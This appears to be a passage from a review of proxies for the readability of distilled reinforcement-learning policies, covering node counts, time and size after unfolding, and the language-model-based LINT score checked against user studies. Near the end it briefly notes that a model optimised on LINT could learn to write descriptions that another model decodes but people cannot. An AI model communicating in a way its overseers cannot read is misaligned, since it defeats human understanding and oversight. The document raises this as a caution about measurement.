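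Kohler and colleagues point out that human studies of interpretability are costly, though payments to lay readers can be modest. Tambwekar and Gombolay paid each of 231 people $4 for a session that took 18 minutes on average, or $924 in total. At that rate, two groups of 104 would cost $832 and two groups of 980 would cost $7,840, before the marketplace's fees and the researchers' own time. Specialists are harder to recruit at any price, and a single hospital or control room may not employ 104 of them. With so few available, it makes sense to ask each one many questions and to look only for differences large enough to affect their work.

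## Estimating readability without human readers

A study with human readers can compare only a handful of policies, but a developer may have thousands to choose from, since every round of DAgger and every pruning step produces another candidate. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 students for their 2025 evaluation. Showing each one to ten lay readers, at the $4 per person that Tambwekar and Gombolay paid, would have cost $1.6 million. Researchers therefore use proxies for readability that a computer can calculate. A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with what readers can do, and few researchers have checked whether it does.

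### Why node counts and running times mislead

The usual proxy for a decision tree's readability is its number of nodes or leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts leaves because their number stays the same however a programmer writes the code. It also notes that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests use clearer features.

A node count doesn't show how the nodes are arranged. The power grid tree from Dmitruka and Freivalds has 100 leaves and is 18 levels deep, while a balanced tree with 100 leaves would need at most seven tests for any decision. A summary of the nodes doesn't replace reading them either. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* lists the features that its trees of about 1,800 tests use most often, and calls this "an interpretable audit trail". The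 distance to the nearest target appears in 18 percent of the tests, but a reader can't tell from that what the agent does at any particular distance.

Node counts are also hard to compare across policy classes. A neural network has no tests to count, and a single test in an oblique tree can contain a weight for every feature. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count parameters instead, which puts all the classes on one scale. But this counts thresholds and weights equally, even though comparing a number with a threshold is easier for a reader than multiplying it by a weight.

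Short code can be very hard to read. Bashir and colleagues compared plain C programs with winning entries from a contest for obfuscated code. The plain program for estimating π had 11 lines, and the contest entry had 6. For Karel and MicroRTS programs, however, people tended to give longer programs lower ratings. In *Back to the Future*, a study of code readability, Wang and Barr (2026) describe a compact function that calculates the day of the week using month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible readability score, but four established automatic measures placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of 1,100 code samples.

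Every policy takes some time to choose an action, so running time seems a fairer measure, although raw times depend heavily on the software. A numerical library multiplies whole matrices with one optimised command, so a network with 64 hidden units may take hardly any longer than one with two. A decision tree run in slower code may take longer than either network, even if it has only one test.

### Time and size after unfolding

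Kohler and colleagues dealt with this problem by unfolding every policy into plain, sequential Python before measuring it. They then took two measurements:

- **Time per action**, which stands for the effort of following one decision.
- **Size in bytes**, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

These correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. To see how they can disagree, consider four policies for a task like MountainCar, with two features and three actions. This table counts arithmetic operations and comparisons as a rough guide to time, and lines of unfolded code as a rough guide to size:

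| Unfolded policy | Operations for one action | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one test | 1 | 4 |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 10 | 3,070 |
| Linear policy | 14 or 15 | 9 |
| Network with two hidden units | 24 or 25 | 11 |

The deep tree takes less time per action than the network but is almost 300 times longer. In the experiments by Kohler and colleagues, trees were also faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees. A researcher who reported only one measure could therefore conclude that either class is more readable, depending on the measure.

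Without unfolding, policies of very different sizes had similar measurements, probably because the fixed overhead of calling a library hid the computation needed for the arithmetic. After unfolding, every extra weight or test added to the measurements.

Using either measure still means treating the reader as a kind of computer. Python takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, but most people can see that −0.47 is below −0.3 much faster than they can multiply −0.47 by 0.969. Time per action therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is to trace than a formula. Size in bytes depends on the names in the code. Replacing "s4" with "angular_velocity" makes a program larger but easier to understand, so a fair comparison has to use the same names throughout. Neither measure reflects whether the names are correct or the features mean anything to the reader.

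### Return against readability

These measures let Kohler and colleagues plot each student's return against its readability and look for the best compromise. No policy class was best on every task. A tree did best on Pong and a small network on Lunar Lander.

The tasks may explain this. A Pong agent mostly has to decide whether its paddle is too high or too low, which suits a test with a threshold. A lander has to balance its angle against several speeds, which suits a weighted sum. The trees that Paleja and colleagues trained for Lunar Lander also did much better with formulas in their leaves than with fixed actions. A developer who picks a class before looking at the task may therefore give up return, readability or both.

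None of the students solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state features in this evaluation. A low time or size is of little use there, because a short program that plays badly isn't a readable solution.

The number of state features was also the strongest predictor of both time and size across tasks. This makes sense for linear policies and networks, whose formulas grow with every feature. A linear policy for MountainCar has 9 numbers, whereas one for a game with 180 features and 18 actions would have 3,258. Removing features that a policy doesn't need may therefore improve readability more than switching to another policy class. However, games with many features also tend to be harder in other ways, so comparing tasks can't show how much of the effect comes from the features alone.

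### Checking a proxy against people

Kohler and colleagues tested none of these policies on people. They argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, such as that trees are more readable than networks. This agreement is a useful sanity check, since a measure that rated a huge network as more readable than a tree with one test would clearly be wrong, but it is weak evidence that the measures work.

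One reason is that the beliefs have little support. Many of the works cited for them didn't test readers, and the studies that did used small trees and small or simplified networks. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. The two measures also give different results for trees and networks, so they can't both confirm the same ranking. Part of the case for unfolding is that raw measurements contradict the belief that larger policies are harder to read. If researchers choose a method because it gives the expected ranking, they can't also count that ranking as a successful test.

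Developers usually need a readability measure to choose between two particular policies. Even if a measure agreed perfectly with common beliefs about whole classes of policies, that wouldn't show it could help with this choice. Developers already know that a small tree is easier to trace than a large network. It would be more useful to know whether readers find a tree with 40 leaves easier than an oblique tree with 10, and common beliefs don't settle that.

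*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested a proxy of this kind on people, though with classifiers rather than policies. The proxy was the number of operations a model performs on a given input, which is close to time per action. In one of the study's trees, an input that reached a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations, and one that reached depth 10 took 32.

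The study recruited 1,000 people and analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a small neural network, then worked out the output again after a small change to the input. Someone guessing would have about a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly.

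| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer as the number of operations rose, which supports using time per action to predict how long a reader will need. The support for using it to predict accuracy is weaker. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy clearly fell with more operations for trees, but they found no clear trend for the other two models. They also describe six earlier studies, with 900 people in total, in which more complex rule sets slowed readers down without significantly affecting their accuracy.

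The experiment also adds to the evidence that people can trace trees more accurately than formulas. The difference may be partly due to how Slack and colleagues presented the formula, since participants had to finish with a calculation involving a power, which the researchers suggested typing into a search engine. Participants struggled with models that needed more than about 100 operations, but all of those were neural networks, so it isn't clear whether people would also struggle with a tree whose paths were equally long.

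No comparable evidence supports size in bytes as a measure of readability. To test it, researchers would need to ask people about a policy's overall behaviour and check whether their answers get worse as the unfolded code gets longer.

### The LINT score

Bashir and colleagues proposed a proxy that doesn't count anything in the program. Their LINT score (short for "LLM-based interpretability") assumes that if a program is readable, it should be possible to describe its behaviour in ordinary words and rebuild it from the description. Language models do all the work:

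1. The first model receives the program and a guide to its programming language. It describes the program's behaviour without using programming terms or giving line-by-line instructions.
2. Another model checks that the description follows these restrictions. If it doesn't, the first model writes a new one.
3. A third model receives the description and the language guide, but not the program, and writes a program that should behave in the same way.
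4. The researcher runs the two programs and compares their behaviour.

The main version of the score is the rebuilt program's fidelity to the original, measured over the states that the original visits. Bashir and colleagues repeat the process and average the results, because a language model may write a different description each time. They also use a second version, the difference between the two programs' returns, for which lower is better.

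The restrictions in the first step prevent the model from simply translating the code into words. Without them, it could list every weight of a neural network, and the third model could rebuild the network from a description that no person could follow.

In one successful attempt on Karel's maze program, the first model wrote that Karel turns right whenever the way to the right is clear, and otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear. The rebuilt program arranged its loops and conditions differently but behaved identically, so it scored 1. Other attempts failed, and the program's average score was 0.626.

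### LINT on padded programs

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), an early version of the work, tested the score only on obfuscated programs, on the assumption that they are harder to read. The models rebuilt ordinary C programs. In the later paper, they rebuilt all ten ordinary C programs and none of the contest entries.

Bashir and colleagues added two amounts of useless code to policies. The larger amount was about 35 lines for MicroRTS and 5 or 6 for Karel.

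| Measure | Original | Short padding | Longer padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS, same action | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| Karel, same action | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |
| MicroRTS, difference in return | 0.880 | 0.951 | 1.031 |
| Karel, difference in return | 0.750 | 1.026 | 1.071 |

More padding gave worse scores on every measure, and all the differences were significant except the last step for Karel's return. This shows that LINT responds to clutter, but a line count would also do that. The C programs are a better test of what LINT adds, because their unreadable versions were shorter than the readable ones.

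### LINT compared with human answers

Bashir and colleagues then compared LINT with the answers from their two user studies, in which people rated programs and picked the video that matched each one. As a baseline, they also asked the same language model directly to score the programs' interpretability from 0 to 1.

| Human answers | Correlation with LINT | Correlation with direct score |
|---|---|---|
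| Karel, ratings | 0.447 | 0.02 |
| Karel, right video | 0.204 | −0.03 |
| MicroRTS, ratings | 0.278 | −0.16 |
| MicroRTS, right video | 0.126 | −0.07 |

LINT's correlations are all positive and statistically significant, but they look weak, especially for the videos. Much of this weakness arises because LINT gives each program one score, while some people understand a given program and others don't. Judging by the published averages, even a score that perfectly matched each program's share of correct answers would have had a correlation of only about 0.31 on Karel and 0.15 on MicroRTS. LINT's correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 are fairly good by comparison.

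The bigger weakness is that LINT ranked only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS ones, two of which were padded copies of the others. The significance tests have larger samples only because they count every person's answer. On Karel, LINT separated two easier programs, which scored 0.932 and 0.626, from three harder ones, which all scored below 0.05. It couldn't distinguish between the harder ones, although about twice as many people chose the right video for Seeder as for TopOff. Bashir and colleagues conclude that LINT can detect large differences in readability but may miss small ones.

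The direct scores were no help. The model scored both padded MicroRTS programs higher than the originals, at 0.64 versus 0.39 and 0.75 versus 0.68. It may have treated extra detail as a sign of clarity. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found a similar contrast for written rules that people have to interpret. When a language model worked through concrete cases, the results tracked how much people disagreed about the rules, but asking a model to judge the likely disagreement directly worked poorly. In both studies, the better method had the model use the text in a task before producing a score.

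Researchers still use direct scoring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, for example, had language models judge their distilled rules, alongside the parameter counts. Newer models may be better at this than the one Bashir and colleagues used. Wang and Barr made ordinary code less readable in 13 controlled ways and checked whether automatic scores fell. The best direct scores from a language model fell in about 95 percent of cases for Java and 93 percent for Python. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) also cites a benchmark of ten models as validation for using them to judge readability. Neither result involves distilled policies, whose code is often unlike anything a person would write.

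### Why a better model may give a worse estimate

All the LINT experiments used GPT-4, a model from 2023. No one seems to have published a replication with a current model, so it is unclear whether the correlations still hold.

A more capable model could easily weaken LINT's correlations with people's answers, because LINT measures what a model can explain and rebuild. In Karel's TopOff program, the two inner loops never run. Only 31 percent of people chose the right video for it, and its LINT score with GPT-4 was also low, at 0.046. A better model might detect that the loops are useless, describe what Karel actually does, and rebuild the behaviour exactly. The score would then rise to 1, but people would find the program as hard as before. If only TopOff's score changed, LINT's correlation with the video answers on Karel would fall from 0.204 to about −0.07.

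The same applies to padding. A model that recognises useless code will leave it out of the description, so the padded and original programs will get the same score, even though people rated the padded ones as less interpretable. A model that is good at algebra could also work out the strategy behind the nine numbers of the MountainCar policy, which few readers would do themselves. If every program scores close to 1, LINT can't rank them.

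Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a model means assuming a level of knowledge and thinking time that may not match the reader's. They mainly discuss the risk that a model will underrate a program because it lacks knowledge the reader has. That was a reasonable concern with GPT-4, but as models improve, overrating seems the more likely problem. Wang and Barr already report something similar for direct scoring, where GPT-6.1 overrated code with subtle defects because it relied on high-level summaries.

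Using a weak model isn't a reliable solution either, because it can fail to follow what people find easy, just as a strong model can follow what they find impossible. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave people and five language models the same odd-one-out task, which tests whether a pattern inside a neural network is recognisable from examples. The smallest model's accuracy correlated least with people's, at 0.64, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the others.

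A researcher can at least check for this by also scoring some programs that people have already read, such as the five Karel programs. If the new model's scores no longer separate StairClimber from TopOff, its scores for other programs probably don't reflect how readable they are to people.

### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what the reader will have to do:

| Question | Most suitable measure | What it leaves out |
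|---|---|---|
| How long will it take to work out one action? | Time or operations per action, after unfolding | Whether the reader understands the action |
| How much is there to read? | Size after unfolding | Whether the names and structure help |
| Can someone describe the behaviour in words? | LINT | The difference between the model's ability and the reader's |
| Can readers predict the policy or find its faults? | No established proxy | – |

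An operator checking single decisions needs a low time per action, while a committee approving a whole policy needs a small size. These two can conflict, so a paper that claims readability in general should report both. The last question matters most for safety, and at present only a test with people can answer it.

Using any of these measures as a target is risky, because a method may lower the number without helping anyone understand the policy. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) present a Seaquest agent that uses readable rules to choose between skills such as surfacing and fighting. An earlier system with rules for individual actions needed 16 rules and about 24 checks per decision, while the new agent needs at most four rules and three checks. The policy as a whole is no simpler, however, because a separate neural network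 carries out each skill.

Much of the complexity has moved into the skills' networks, which the rule count leaves out. A rule such as "if an enemy is close, fight" explains the agent's goal but not whether the submarine will turn left or fire. Emunds and colleagues state this limit and leave a user study for later. But an automatic search told to minimise the number of rules could do so by moving as much complexity as possible into the networks. Unfolding the entire agent, including its networks, would reveal that complexity.

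LINT has a similar weakness. Bashir and colleagues warn against using it as an objective because the first model could learn to write descriptions that the third model can decode but people can't. Simple counts are harder to cheat but can be difficult to optimise. Kohler and colleagues (2026) found that training trees directly on a trade-off between reward and interpretability often fails because this training hides part of the state from the learner.

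Developers can also optimise the wrong measure. Lage and colleagues trained hundreds of accurate classifiers on each of several datasets and ranked them by four proxies, including the number of nodes and the average path length. The best model by one proxy could rank very low by another. They then searched for the trees whose outputs people could work out fastest, using people's response times to choose which tree to test next. The search led to trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and to trees that used few features on the census data. A proxy chosen in advance might therefore have suited only one of these two datasets.

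Setting a limit on a readability measure is less risky than minimising it. A developer can discard trees with thousands of nodes without assuming that 40 leaves are better than 50, then show the remaining few to readers. In simulations by Lage and colleagues, computing the right measure on a small sample of cases could identify good models better than computing the wrong one precisely, so even a short test with people may be more useful than an exact count of nodes or leaves. In a pilot with online workers, response times varied too much to guide the search at a reasonable cost. Longer sessions with a few machine learning researchers gave steadier results, and Lage and colleagues recommend running such tests with the people who will use the model.
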